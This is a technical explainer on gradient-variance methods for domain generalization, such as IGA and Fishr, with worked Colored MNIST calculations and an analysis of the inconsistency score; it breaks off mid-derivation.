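# Gradient variance across training domains as a test for invariant features

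## Training on several domains to predict in an unseen one

Domain generalization is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it predicts well on data from a source absent from training. A developer might train a tumour detector on tissue slides from three hospitals and then install it in a fourth. Since about 2020, several research groups have approached the problem through gradients, which a training procedure uses to adjust each weight of a neural network. They compare the averages or variances of the gradients from different sources. Where these differ, the researchers suspect that the model relies on a pattern that holds in the training data but will fail elsewhere.

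### Domains and features

A domain, which many authors call an "environment", is one source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. Each example from a domain pairs an input with a label. Distribution shift means these pairs follow a different distribution in use than in training.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines the task as learning from labelled data from several training domains, with no data from the test domain, not even unlabelled inputs. The learner can therefore predict well in the test domain only if some regularity holds both there and in the training domains, and every method has to assume what kind of regularity it is.

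The usual example is a classifier of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well in training by classifying the landscape, then fail on a cow standing on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show how training on several domains can help. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another. Pasture strongly predicts "cow" in both countries, but not equally strongly, while the animal's shape identifies a cow equally well in both. Pasture is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label changes between domains. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, one whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, including the unseen one.

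Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, write the definition as an equation. A feature $h(X)$ of the input $X$ is invariant if, for every domain $e$,

$$P(Y \mid h(X), e) = P(Y \mid h(X)),$$

so that once the feature is known, learning which domain the example came from says nothing more about the label $Y$. Whether a feature passes depends on which domains one admits. If the set includes photographs taken in complete darkness, even the animal's shape fails. If every animal will always appear in its natural habitat, the background keeps adding information about the label, and throwing it away costs accuracy.

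The training domains also have to differ in their spurious features, so a few very different domains can be more useful than many similar ones. If 85% of the cow photos from each country had been taken on pasture, comparing the countries could not show that pasture is unreliable. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a linear model with Gaussian data, the invariant part of the input can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data if the spurious features do not vary across domains.

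### Why ordinary training picks up a spurious feature

Training needs a measure of error. The loss on one example is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the weights $\theta$ with the smallest average loss over all training domains:

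$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R_e(\theta), \qquad R_e(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i^e),\,y_i^e\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training domains, $R_e$ is the average loss in domain $e$, $n_e$ is the number of examples there, $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $f_\theta$ is the model. The objective depends on the domains only through an average, which discards information about how a feature's usefulness varies across domains. If the spurious feature lowers that average more than the invariant one does, ERM favours the spurious feature.

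Networks can also come to rely on spurious patterns because they are easier to learn. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that these patterns are often simpler to detect than the real phenomenon, as a large green texture is simpler to detect than the outline of a cow, and that networks with more weights than they need tend to settle on simple solutions. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, note that most networks built to detect Covid-19 from chest scans proved useless in the clinic because they had picked up features such as the patient's age or body position.

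### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues designed a small artificial task in which the spurious feature is known in advance. It starts from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and builds each example in three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is below 5, and 1 if it is 5 or above.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, the one the model must predict.
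3. Colour the digit so that red goes with final label 1 and green with final label 0, but break this rule in a fixed share of cases, which depends on the domain.

The rule linking colour to label holds for 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. Colour is the spurious feature, because a colour that indicated one label in training mostly indicates the other in the test domain. Shape, which here means whether the outline looks like a digit below 5, is the invariant feature. It agrees with the final label 75% of the time in all three domains because labels are randomly flipped at the same rate in each.

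Two idealized models mark the ends of the scale. One looks only at colour and assigns 85% probability to the label that the colour suggests, which is the best single figure for the two training domains together. The other looks only at shape and assigns 75%. Their accuracies and average losses follow by arithmetic:

| Domain | Accuracy, colour only | Accuracy, shape only | Loss, colour only | Loss, shape only |
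|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 80% | 80% | 75% | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Training, 90% | 90% | 75% | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Test, 10% | 10% | 75% | 1.72 | 0.56 |

On the training data, colour is the better predictor on both counts. A model given both features should still follow colour when the two disagree, because the odds in favour of colour's answer are 85 to 15, or about 5.7, while the odds in favour of shape's answer are 75 to 25, or 3. Shape can change the model's confidence but not its answer, so the most accurate rule for the pooled training data still scores 10% in the test domain.

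ERM goes wrong here because 25% of the labels are flipped. If only 5% were flipped, shape would predict the label with odds of 19 to 1 and outweigh colour, so ERM would have little reason to go wrong. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence in text classification, using planted words that agreed with the label more often in one training domain than in the other. As added label noise weakened the genuine signal, ERM relied more on the planted words, and its accuracy collapsed when their link to the label was reversed.

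### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Colored MNIST varies how a feature relates to the label across domains, while many other datasets vary how the inputs look. PACS, a common benchmark, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A typical test trains a model on three of these styles and has it predict in the fourth. A photograph of a dog has textures that no sketch contains, but both images have the label "dog".

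Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, named the two cases correlation shift and diversity shift and gave each a measure between 0 and 1. Let $z$ be a value of a feature that does not determine the label, with probability $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ in the test domain. Values that occur in only one of the two contribute to diversity shift. Values that occur in both, but with different label probabilities, contribute to correlation shift. For features with separate values, such as colours, the measures are

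$$D_{\text{div}}=\tfrac12\sum_{z\ \text{in one only}}|p(z)-q(z)|, \qquad D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\sum_{z\ \text{in both}}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|.$$

In Colored MNIST, for example, red and green are equally common, and both occur in training and test, so the diversity shift in colour is zero. The probability that the label matches the colour falls from 85% in training to 10% in test, which gives a correlation shift of 0.75. Ye and colleagues used a trained network to estimate both shifts on existing datasets and found that one or the other dominated in most of them.

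In medical images, spurious correlations can be hard to distinguish from diversity shift. Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides, has training images from three hospitals and test images from a fourth. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) lists traces of how each laboratory stained its slides or collected its samples among the features that may work in training and mislead afterwards. Ye and colleagues measured mostly diversity shift in this dataset, although such traces sound like a spurious correlation. The difference matters for any method that compares training domains, because the comparison can reveal a correlation that varies among them, but the training data contain no direct trace of a stain that none of the training hospitals uses.

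### Gradients and the parts of a network

A neural network classifier consists of a feature extractor and a classifier head. The extractor is made up of the lower layers, which turn an image or text into a list of numbers called features. The head is the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each label and converts these sums into probabilities. Grunenwald and colleagues used a language model with frozen weights as the extractor and trained only the head. The head is much smaller than the extractor. For PACS, Ramé and colleagues used a standard image network with more than twenty million weights, of which 14,343 belong to the head.

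The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight. Each entry is a derivative, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. Training takes many small steps, each of which lowers the weights with positive entries, because raising them would increase the loss, and raises the weights with negative entries.

A per-sample gradient is the gradient of the loss on a single example. Training code normally computes only the average gradient over a batch, because a training step needs nothing else. The average does not show how much the gradients vary from one example to another.

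### Two earlier tests of invariance

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed along with Colored MNIST, looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Colour does not qualify, because the best classifier based on colour should be 80% confident in one domain and 90% in the other, whereas the best one based on shape should be 75% confident in both. The practical version multiplies the model's output by a fixed factor of 1 and penalizes the squared gradient of each domain's loss with respect to that factor. This gradient is zero when no small rescaling of the output would improve the fit.

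*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes V-REx, which encourages equal loss in every training domain by adding the variance of the domain losses, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the training objective. In the table above, the colour-only model has unequal training losses and the shape-only model has equal ones, so a large enough weight gives the shape-only model the lower objective despite its higher average loss. If one domain has noisier labels than the rest, even a perfect model has a higher loss there, and V-REx can then worsen good predictions in the other domains to make the losses match.

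### From losses to gradients

IRM uses a gradient, but only with respect to one artificial factor. The gradients with respect to the model's weights contain more information, as the colour-only model shows. Suppose it has a single weight, applied to an input that is +1 for red and −1 for green. ERM stops at the weight that gives 85% confidence. There, the per-sample gradient is −0.15 for images whose colour agrees with their label and +0.85 for images whose colour disagrees. The average is −0.05 in the 90% domain and +0.05 in the 80% domain. ERM stops because these averages cancel, although a step on the first domain alone would raise the weight and a step on the second alone would lower it. If the same model uses shape instead, at 75% confidence, the per-sample gradients are −0.25 and +0.75, and their average is zero in both training domains and in the test domain.

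*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) generalizes from cases like this one. If the average gradients of two domains point in a similar direction, a step that helps in one also helps in the other. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the step teaches an invariant feature. Ramé and colleagues look beyond the averages to the variance of per-sample gradients within each domain. In the toy model, the single weight represents colour by construction, but in a real network colour and shape are spread over millions of weights, and nobody knows beforehand which features are spurious. The toy model therefore doesn't show whether gradients can reveal which features a real network relies on.

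## Computing gradient variance and reading the result

In the colour-only model of Colored MNIST, the average gradient was −0.05 in one training domain and +0.05 in the other. The individual gradients also vary more in one domain than in the other. "Gradient variance across domains" can mean either the variance of the domain averages around their common mean or the variance of the per-sample gradients within each domain, compared across domains. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in the first sense for its own penalty and in the second for Fishr. The two measures can give conflicting results for the same model, so they need separate definitions.

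### Between-domain variance

Let $g_i^e$ be the per-sample gradient of example $i$ in domain $e$, a list with one entry per weight. The domain mean gradient $\bar g_e$ is the average of these lists over the domain, and $\bar g$ is the average of the domain means. The between-domain variance $B$ is the average squared distance of the domain means from $\bar g$:

$$\bar g_e=\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e} g_i^e,\qquad \bar g=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\bar g_e,\qquad B=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\lVert \bar g_e-\bar g\rVert^2 .$$

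The double bars denote the length of a list, so the squared length is the sum of its squared entries. For the colour-only model, the overall mean is zero, and $B=(0.05^2+0.05^2)/2=0.0025$.

Koyama and Yamaguchi's method, Inter-environment Gradient Alignment (IGA), adds a multiple of $B$ to the training loss. To justify this, they imagine taking one small training step on each domain separately, from the same starting weights. If the resulting models all make the same predictions, then knowing the domain does not change the prediction, which is what invariance requires. They show that the disagreement among these models is roughly proportional to $B$.

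One can also keep each weight's variance separate instead of adding them up. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, do this while training a small language model on the worked solutions of a larger one. The larger model restates each problem in terms of mathematics, medicine, law and science while keeping its logical structure. They compute the variance of each weight's gradient across the four versions. They attribute a high variance to features of the subject matter and shrink the updates to that weight. Their method is also called IGA, but it is different from the 2020 method.

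An identity that Chen and colleagues use connects $B$ to invariant risk minimization (IRM):

$$B=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\lVert\bar g_e\rVert^2-\lVert\bar g\rVert^2 .$$

ERM stops where the average gradient $\bar g$ is zero, so the last term disappears there and $B$ equals the average squared length of the domain gradients. This average is the IRM penalty applied to all the weights instead of one scaling factor. If the between-domain variance $B$ is also zero there, every domain's gradient is zero and no domain would gain from a small change in the weights. Away from that point, zero variance means only that all domains would gain from the same change.

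### Within-domain variance and the variance gap

The within-domain variance $v_e$ describes the scatter inside one domain. It has one entry per weight, and the square applies to each entry separately:

$$v_e=\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\big(g_i^e-\bar g_e\big)^2 .$$

Ten typical images from each domain are enough to compute the gradient variance for the colour weight. In the 90% domain, nine images have a gradient of −0.15 and one has +0.85, so the mean is −0.05. The nine lie 0.10 below the mean and the other lies 0.90 above it. Their squared distances add up to $9\times0.01+0.81=0.90$, and dividing by ten gives a variance of 0.09. In the 80% domain, eight images lie 0.20 below the mean of +0.05 and two lie 0.80 above it. Their squared distances add up to $8\times0.04+2\times0.64=1.60$, which gives a variance of 0.16. The variance gap is therefore $0.16-0.09=0.07$.

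Fishr, the method of Ramé and colleagues, penalizes this gap. With $\bar v$ for the average of the $v_e$ over domains, the Fishr penalty is

$$F=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\lVert v_e-\bar v\rVert^2 .$$

For the single colour weight, $\bar v$ is 0.125, each domain lies 0.035 away from it, and $F$ is about 0.0012.

Fishr pushes the within-domain gradient variances to be equal, not small. In the shape-only model, the variance for the shape weight is 0.1875 in both domains, so the penalty on that weight is zero even though 0.1875 is higher than both figures for colour. A method that pushed the variances towards zero would favour the colour-only model, whose variance averages 0.125. The shape-only model has larger gradients because a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, and shape cannot predict the flips.

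*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) misdescribes the Fishr penalty. Its related work section mentions variance, but its introduction and formal definition present Fishr as minimizing the squared distance between the gradient vectors of different domains, which would make it a version of the 2020 IGA. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (2024) compares the two methods for a linear model with two inputs and two domains. IGA drives the difference between the domains' mean gradients to zero, and Fishr does the same for their gradient variances.

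The variance defined above is centred, meaning it measures distances from the domain's mean gradient. The uncentred variance is the average squared gradient. It equals the centred variance plus the square of the mean, so for the colour weight it is 0.0925 in the 90% domain and 0.1625 in the 80% domain. The further a weight's mean gradient is from zero, the more the two variances differ, as the shape-only model will show. The Fishr penalty uses the centred variance, but the uncentred variance is easier to interpret because in the classifier head it reduces to a familiar measure of error.

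### What the variance measures in a classifier head

In a classifier with two labels, 0 and 1, the head adds a constant $b$, called the bias, to the weighted sum of the features $x_j$ and converts the total $z$ into the probability $p$ that the label is 1. With the usual loss,

$$z=\sum_j w_jx_j+b,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \ell=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The derivative of $\ell$ with respect to $p$ is $(p-y)/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. Their product is simply $p-y$. A small rise in $b$ raises $z$ by the same amount, and a small rise in $w_j$ raises it $x_j$ times as much. The per-sample gradients are therefore

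$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b}=p-y,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j}=(p-y)\,x_j .$$

The gradient of the bias is the prediction minus the label, and the gradient of each weight is that error multiplied by the feature. Chen and colleagues show that, with more than two labels, the gradient of the weight connecting feature $j$ to label $k$ is $(p_k-y_k)\,x_j$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. One pass of an image through the network is therefore enough to compute all its gradients in the head, of which the PACS network has 14,343.

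Squaring and averaging these expressions gives the uncentred variances in domain $e$:

$$u_e(b)=\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2,\qquad u_e(w_j)=\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2\,x_{ij}^2 .$$

For the bias, the mean squared gradient is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so matching it across domains amounts to V-REx with squared error in place of the logarithmic loss. For a weight, each example's squared error is multiplied by the square of its feature. Ramé and colleagues make this connection to V-REx in an appendix. Apart from the difference between centred and uncentred variance, applying Fishr to the head is equivalent to applying this form of V-REx once for each feature, with the most influence given to examples in which that feature is strong.

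The repetition can expose a difference that V-REx misses. For example, a classifier of cows and camels might always give 80% to its answer. In one country it is wrong on 10% of photographs with pasture and 30% of the rest, and in another the two rates are reversed. Half of the photographs in each country show pasture, so the overall error rate is 20% in both. The average losses therefore match, and the V-REx penalty is zero. The bias variances also match, at 0.16. But if one feature is 1 for pasture and 0 otherwise, the gradient variances for its weight differ. The mean squared error on pasture photographs is 0.10 in the first country and 0.22 in the second. Only those photographs, half of the total, contribute to the weight's gradient, so its uncentred variances are 0.05 and 0.11.

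The formula shows that gradient variance can also differ between domains for two reasons unrelated to spurious features. One is unequal label noise, which is also a problem for V-REx. The other is feature strength. If a feature responds half as strongly to sketches as to photographs, its square is a quarter as large, and the gradient variance for its weight falls accordingly. A variance gap is therefore a reason to suspect a spurious correlation, but it doesn't prove there is one.

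Weights below the head follow the same pattern. By the chain rule, the gradient of any weight in a two-label network is the error $p-y$ times the rate at which $z$ changes with that weight. Its uncentred variance is the mean of the squared error times the squared rate. In the head, the rate is the feature, but in lower layers it depends on all the layers above.

### The colour-only model worked by hand

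In the colour-only model, red is +1, green is −1 and the bias is zero. A weight of 1.73 gives the confidence of 85%. The labels are evenly split, so four cases cover every image:

| Colour | Label | Prediction $p$ | Bias gradient | Colour-weight gradient | Share, 90% domain | Share, 80% domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.85 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 45% | 40% |
| Green | 0 | 0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 45% | 40% |
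| Red | 0 | 0.85 | +0.85 | +0.85 | 5% | 10% |
| Green | 1 | 0.15 | −0.85 | +0.85 | 5% | 10% |

The positive and negative bias gradients cancel, so their mean is zero in both domains. Their variance is $0.9\times0.15^2+0.1\times0.85^2=0.0925$ in the 90% domain and $0.8\times0.15^2+0.2\times0.85^2=0.1625$ in the 80% domain. The centred and uncentred variances are equal here because the mean is zero.

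The bias is the simplest example of how the two kinds of gradient variance can give different results. Its mean gradient is the same in every domain, so it adds nothing to the between-domain variance, but its within-domain variances differ by 0.07. Fishr would not detect this difference if it worked as Do and colleagues describe.

The gap arises because the model is equally confident in both domains but wrong twice as often in one of them, and each confident mistake adds $0.85^2$, or about 0.72, to the sum. V-REx detects the same difference in error rates through the average losses, which are 0.34 and 0.51. The Fishr penalty for this model, counting both the weight and the bias, is about 0.0025.

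### The shape-only model and its unused colour weight

Now let the single feature be shape, coded +1 when the digit looks like label 1 and −1 when it looks like label 0. At 75% confidence, the mean gradient of the shape weight is zero in both domains, and its variance is $0.75\times0.25^2+0.25\times0.75^2=0.1875$. The bias gradient has the same variance. The gradient means and variances match between the domains, and both $B$ and $F$ are zero.

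In a real network, however, the features would probably include colour as well. Suppose the head receives both, gives shape its weight and gives colour a weight of zero. The predictions do not change, but the colour weight still has a gradient, $p-y$ multiplied by the colour. Its size depends on whether shape is right about the label, and its sign on whether colour is:

| Shape | Colour | Colour-weight gradient | Share, 90% domain | Share, 80% domain |
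|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | −0.25 | 67.5% | 60% |
| Right | Wrong | +0.25 | 7.5% | 15% |
| Wrong | Right | −0.75 | 22.5% | 20% |
| Wrong | Wrong | +0.75 | 2.5% | 5% |

The mean is −0.30 in the 90% domain and −0.225 in the 80% domain. Both are negative because colour is usually right when shape is wrong, so raising the colour weight would lower the loss in either domain. The uncentred variance is 0.1875 in both, because squaring removes the sign and leaves only the squared errors of the shape-only model. Subtracting the squared means, 0.09 and about 0.051, gives centred variances of 0.098 and 0.137. The variance gap at the colour weight is therefore 0.039, even though the model's predictions ignore colour.

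The next table collects the figures for both models when the head receives both features.

| Model and weight | Mean gradient, 90% | Mean gradient, 80% | Centred variance, 90% | Centred variance, 80% | Uncentred variance, 90% | Uncentred variance, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-only: colour weight | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.0925 | 0.1625 |
| Colour-only: bias | 0 | 0 | 0.0925 | 0.1625 | 0.0925 | 0.1625 |
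| Colour-only: unused shape weight | −0.11 | −0.145 | 0.080 | 0.141 | 0.0925 | 0.1625 |
| Shape-only: shape weight | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Shape-only: bias | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Shape-only: unused colour weight | −0.30 | −0.225 | 0.098 | 0.137 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The variance gap does not identify the spurious feature. In the colour-only model, the unused shape weight has a gap of 0.061, nearly as large as the colour weight's 0.07, although shape is the invariant feature. The gradients for every weight in the head are computed from the same unequal errors, and the feature only scales each error. Deleting the weights with large gaps would therefore remove shape along with colour.

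### Why colour has to leave the features

Because Fishr compares centred variances, its penalty stays above zero even when the colour weight is zero. As long as the bias stays at zero, no other setting of the two weights brings it to zero either. The variance of the bias gradient is equal across domains only if the colour weight is zero, because otherwise the model's errors depend on how reliable colour is in each domain. But when the colour weight is zero, the variance of its own gradient differs between domains. This difference disappears only when the feature extractor stops passing colour to the head, because the colour weight's gradient is always zero if its input is always zero.

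Fishr can do this when it trains the extractor together with the head, because the gradients in the head depend on the features. With a frozen extractor, such as the language model Grunenwald and colleagues used, colour would stay in the features however the head was trained. Chen and colleagues also trained heads on frozen features, but they first transformed the features with a procedure meant to keep only the part on which one classifier can be optimal in every domain.

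Between-domain variance has the same property. A small regression problem from Koyama and Yamaguchi shows an odd consequence. The first input $x_1$ is random, and the target $y$ is $x_1$ plus noise. The second input $x_2$ is $\varepsilon y$ plus noise, where $\varepsilon$ is a number that changes from domain to domain. All the random terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, with squared-error loss. Since only $x_1$ has a stable relation to the target, the right weights are $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0$.

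At those weights the between-domain variance $B$ is not zero. The remaining error is the noise in $y$, and $x_2$ contains some of that noise, so a gradient step on any one domain would change $\theta_2$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in one domain and 2 in another, the mean gradients of $\theta_2$ are −2 and −4, and $B$ is 1. $B$ is zero only at $\theta_1=2$ and $\theta_2=0$, where the remaining error $y-2x_1$ is uncorrelated with $y$, and therefore with $x_2$ in every domain. IGA recovers the right answer because its final model takes one more gradient step from the weights it found, and the best step size brings $\theta_1$ back from 2 to 1.

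Colored MNIST has a milder version of this effect. Over the whole head, $B$ is 0.0028 for the colour-only model and 0.0014 for the shape-only model, so it ranks them correctly. But with the colour weight held at zero, $B$ continues to fall as the model becomes more confident in shape, reaching about 0.0006 as confidence approaches 100%, even though the correct confidence is 75%. Minimizing the variance alone would therefore produce a model that uses the right feature but is overconfident in it. Only the ordinary loss in the training objective prevents this.

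Uncentred variance avoids the difficulty only for some encodings of colour and shape. When the extractor supplies the two separately, the uncentred variance at the unused colour weight is 0.1875 in both domains. Suppose the extractor instead supplies their sum and difference. A head that gives both new features the same weight can make exactly the same predictions as the shape-only model, but the uncentred variances in the two domains are now 0.225 and 0.2625 for the first weight, and 0.525 and 0.4875 for the second. The first pair differs because the sum is nonzero only for images in which shape and colour point to the same label, and shape predicts the label of such images correctly more often in the 90% domain than in the 80% domain. A network need not encode colour and shape in separate features, so matching uncentred variances would not in general ensure that an unused spurious feature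 stays unused.

Gradient variance also depends on the scale of the features. Doubling a feature and halving its weight leaves every prediction unchanged but doubles the gradient of that weight. The variance becomes four times as large, and that weight's part of the Fishr penalty sixteen times as large. A variance of 0.07, for example, therefore has no meaning by itself. One can compare it with the variance for another domain at the same weights, or track it during training if the scale of the features stays roughly constant, but one cannot compare it with the variance from a different network.

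Cheng and colleagues faced a related choice when they trained their model with LoRA, which keeps each large weight matrix fixed and learns a correction to it, stored as the product of two much smaller matrices. They argue that domains can conflict over the correction as a whole even when neither small matrix shows much gradient variance, so they compute the variance for the full matrix. When they computed it for the small matrices instead, accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points. This drop suggests that the choice of coordinates has practical effects, but it doesn't establish which weights carried shortcuts.

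### Noise in small batches

All the figures so far are exact averages over a domain. During training, a program has to estimate them at each step from only a batch of examples from each domain. With 32 images per domain, the estimates for the colour-only model are hardly usable.

Consider the mean gradients first. The true gap between the two domains is 0.1, and its square is 0.01. A batch mean scatters around the true mean with a variance equal to the within-domain variance divided by the number of examples $n$. With hats for batch estimates, the expected squared gap between domains 1 and 2 is

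$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat g_1-\hat g_2)^2\big]=(\bar g_1-\bar g_2)^2+\frac{v_1}{n}+\frac{v_2}{n}=0.01+\frac{0.09+0.16}{32}\approx0.018 .$$

The noise adds 0.008 to a true value of 0.01. Random errors in the gap would cancel over many batches, but their squares are always positive, so averaging the squared gap over more batches would converge to 0.018. A penalty computed this way partly penalizes within-domain scatter, which has nothing to do with invariance. Estimating the two noise terms from the same batch and subtracting them would remove the bias, but not the scatter.

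The noise is so large because the colour-weight gradients vary much more within each domain than between the two domains. Their variance across the pooled domains is 0.1275, of which 0.125 is the average within-domain variance and 0.0025, or 2%, is between-domain variance.

Koyama and Yamaguchi report that small batches give a flawed estimate of between-domain variance, so they computed it on all the training data at every step. With 20,000 images per domain, the noise term in the colour example would shrink to about 0.00001. They could not train a good invariant model with smaller batches, and say that this kept them from applying the method to larger image collections such as ImageNet.

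The estimate of the variance gap is hardly more reliable. In a batch where a fraction $\hat q$ of the images have the colour that goes with their label, the centred variance of the colour weight is $\hat q(1-\hat q)$. The standard error of $\hat q$ is 0.053 in the 90% domain and 0.071 in the 80% domain. A small error in $\hat q$ causes an error about $|1-2q|$ times as large in the variance, where $q$ is the true fraction. This factor is 0.8 in the 90% domain and 0.6 in the 80% domain, so the variance has a standard error of 0.042 in both. The gap between two independent estimates then has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.042^2+0.042^2}\approx0.06$, which is almost as large as the true gap of 0.07.

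In about one in six pairs of batches, the 80% domain has by chance at least as many matching colours as the 90% domain. The measured gaps in gradient variance and mean gradient are then zero or have the wrong sign, because in this model both depend only on $\hat q$.

The shape-only model has no true gap at its shape weight, but in batches of 32 its measured gap has a standard error of 0.054. A single batch that shows a gap of 0.05 could easily have come from either model. On average, the measured squared gap would be about 0.0085 for the colour-only model and 0.0029 for the shape-only model. Without noise, the shape-only value would be zero, but with noise the colour-only value is only about three times as large. Reducing the standard error of the colour gap to a tenth of the gap would require about 2,400 images per domain.

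This error grows with the size of the network, because $B$ and $F$ both sum squared differences over the weights, and every weight adds noise to the total, even where the domains do not differ. Fishr reduces the error by keeping a moving average of each domain's variance over successive batches. The matched problems of Cheng and colleagues can also reduce it. Each problem appears in all four subjects, so the part of the gradient that comes from its logic is common to the four versions and cancels in a comparison between them. How much noise this removes depends on how faithfully the teacher model preserved the logic. When Cheng and colleagues replaced GPT-4.5 with the open model Qwen3.5 as the teacher, the average score for structural alignment fell from 0.92 to 0.81, and accuracy on unfamiliar problems fell by about 2.1 percentage points.

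## Why equal variances should mean similar loss surfaces

A variance gap shows that a model's errors differ between domains. To explain why closing the gap should help in a domain absent from training, Ramé and colleagues compare the domains' loss surfaces. A domain's loss surface is its average loss $R_e(\theta)$ as a function of the weights. They argue that if the surfaces of two domains have the same height and shape around the trained weights, the model probably handles both domains in the same way. Because gradient variance approximates the curvature of the surface, matching the variances should make the surfaces similar.

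### The inconsistency score

*Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) supplied the starting point, a score for detecting patchwork solutions. Its example is a learner with two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with red arrows marking the moves and the other with handwritten solutions. A learner who reads the arrows in one and the handwriting in the other can solve every puzzle in both, but will fail with a new book. If this learner forgot how to read handwriting, they would fail completely on the handwritten book but do no worse on the one with arrows. Someone who had learned to play chess and then forgot how would do worse on both.

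The score applies this test to the weights of a model. Starting from the trained weights $\theta^*$, let $N_A^\varepsilon$ be all the weights one can reach along a path on which the loss in domain A never changes by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. From A's point of view, these weights are all equally good. The score measures how badly they can do in another domain B. In the version that Ramé and colleagues use, it is

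$$\mathcal I^{\varepsilon}(\theta^*)=\max_{A,B}\ \max_{\theta\in N_A^{\varepsilon}}\big|R_B(\theta)-R_A(\theta^*)\big| .$$

The original definition has $R_A(\theta)$ in place of $R_A(\theta^*)$, which changes the result by at most $\varepsilon$.

Parascandolo and colleagues illustrate a high score with a small network fitting a curve that steps from 0 to 1 and then to 2 as the input $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Domain A contains the inputs below 0.5 and domain B the rest. The network has two hidden units, one for each step. The upper step lies near $x=0.75$, so changing the weight on its unit from 1 to −0.5 leaves the loss in A unchanged but lowers the output near $x=1$ from 2 to 0.5.

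This example also shows a weakness of the score, which can be high because the domains contain different inputs, even without a spurious feature. The target is the same function of $x$ in both domains, so the relation the network has learned is invariant. The score is high only because A contains no inputs for which the upper step matters.

### Splitting the score into loss and curvature

To make the score computable, Ramé and colleagues assume that $\theta^*$ is a minimum of the loss in every domain and that each loss surface is a quadratic bowl around it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so with $d=\theta-\theta^*$ the loss is

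$$R_e(\theta)=R_e(\theta^*)+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}H_e\,d .$$

The Hessian $H_e$ is the matrix of second derivatives of domain $e$'s loss. Each diagonal entry is the curvature along one weight, or how quickly that weight's gradient changes as the weight changes. The loss surface has to curve upwards in every direction.

The region $N_A^\varepsilon$ is then the set of moves with $\tfrac12 d^\top H_A d\le\varepsilon$, and the quantity to maximize is the absolute value of

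$$R_B(\theta^*)-R_A(\theta^*)+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}H_B\,d .$$

The last term is never negative. If B has the higher loss at $\theta^*$, nothing in the sum is negative and the absolute value makes no difference. If B has the lower loss, exchanging the roles of A and B gives a larger result, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The maximum over all pairs is therefore

$$\mathcal I^{\varepsilon}(\theta^*)=\max_{A,B}\Big(R_B(\theta^*)-R_A(\theta^*)+\max_{\frac12 d^{\top}H_Ad\,\le\,\varepsilon}\tfrac12\,d^{\top}H_B\,d\Big).$$

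This is Proposition 1 of Ramé and colleagues. It splits the score into a difference in loss, which V-REx already penalizes, and a curvature term. Parascandolo and colleagues had only the curvature term, because they assumed zero loss in both domains.

If the Hessians are diagonal, with entries $\lambda_i^A$ and $\lambda_i^B$, the curvature term has a simple form. Substituting $t_i=d_i\sqrt{\lambda_i^A/2}$ turns the constraint into $\sum_i t_i^2\le\varepsilon$ and the rise in B's loss into $\sum_i t_i^2\,\lambda_i^B/\lambda_i^A$. The worst case puts the whole allowance $\varepsilon$ on the weight with the largest ratio, so the term equals

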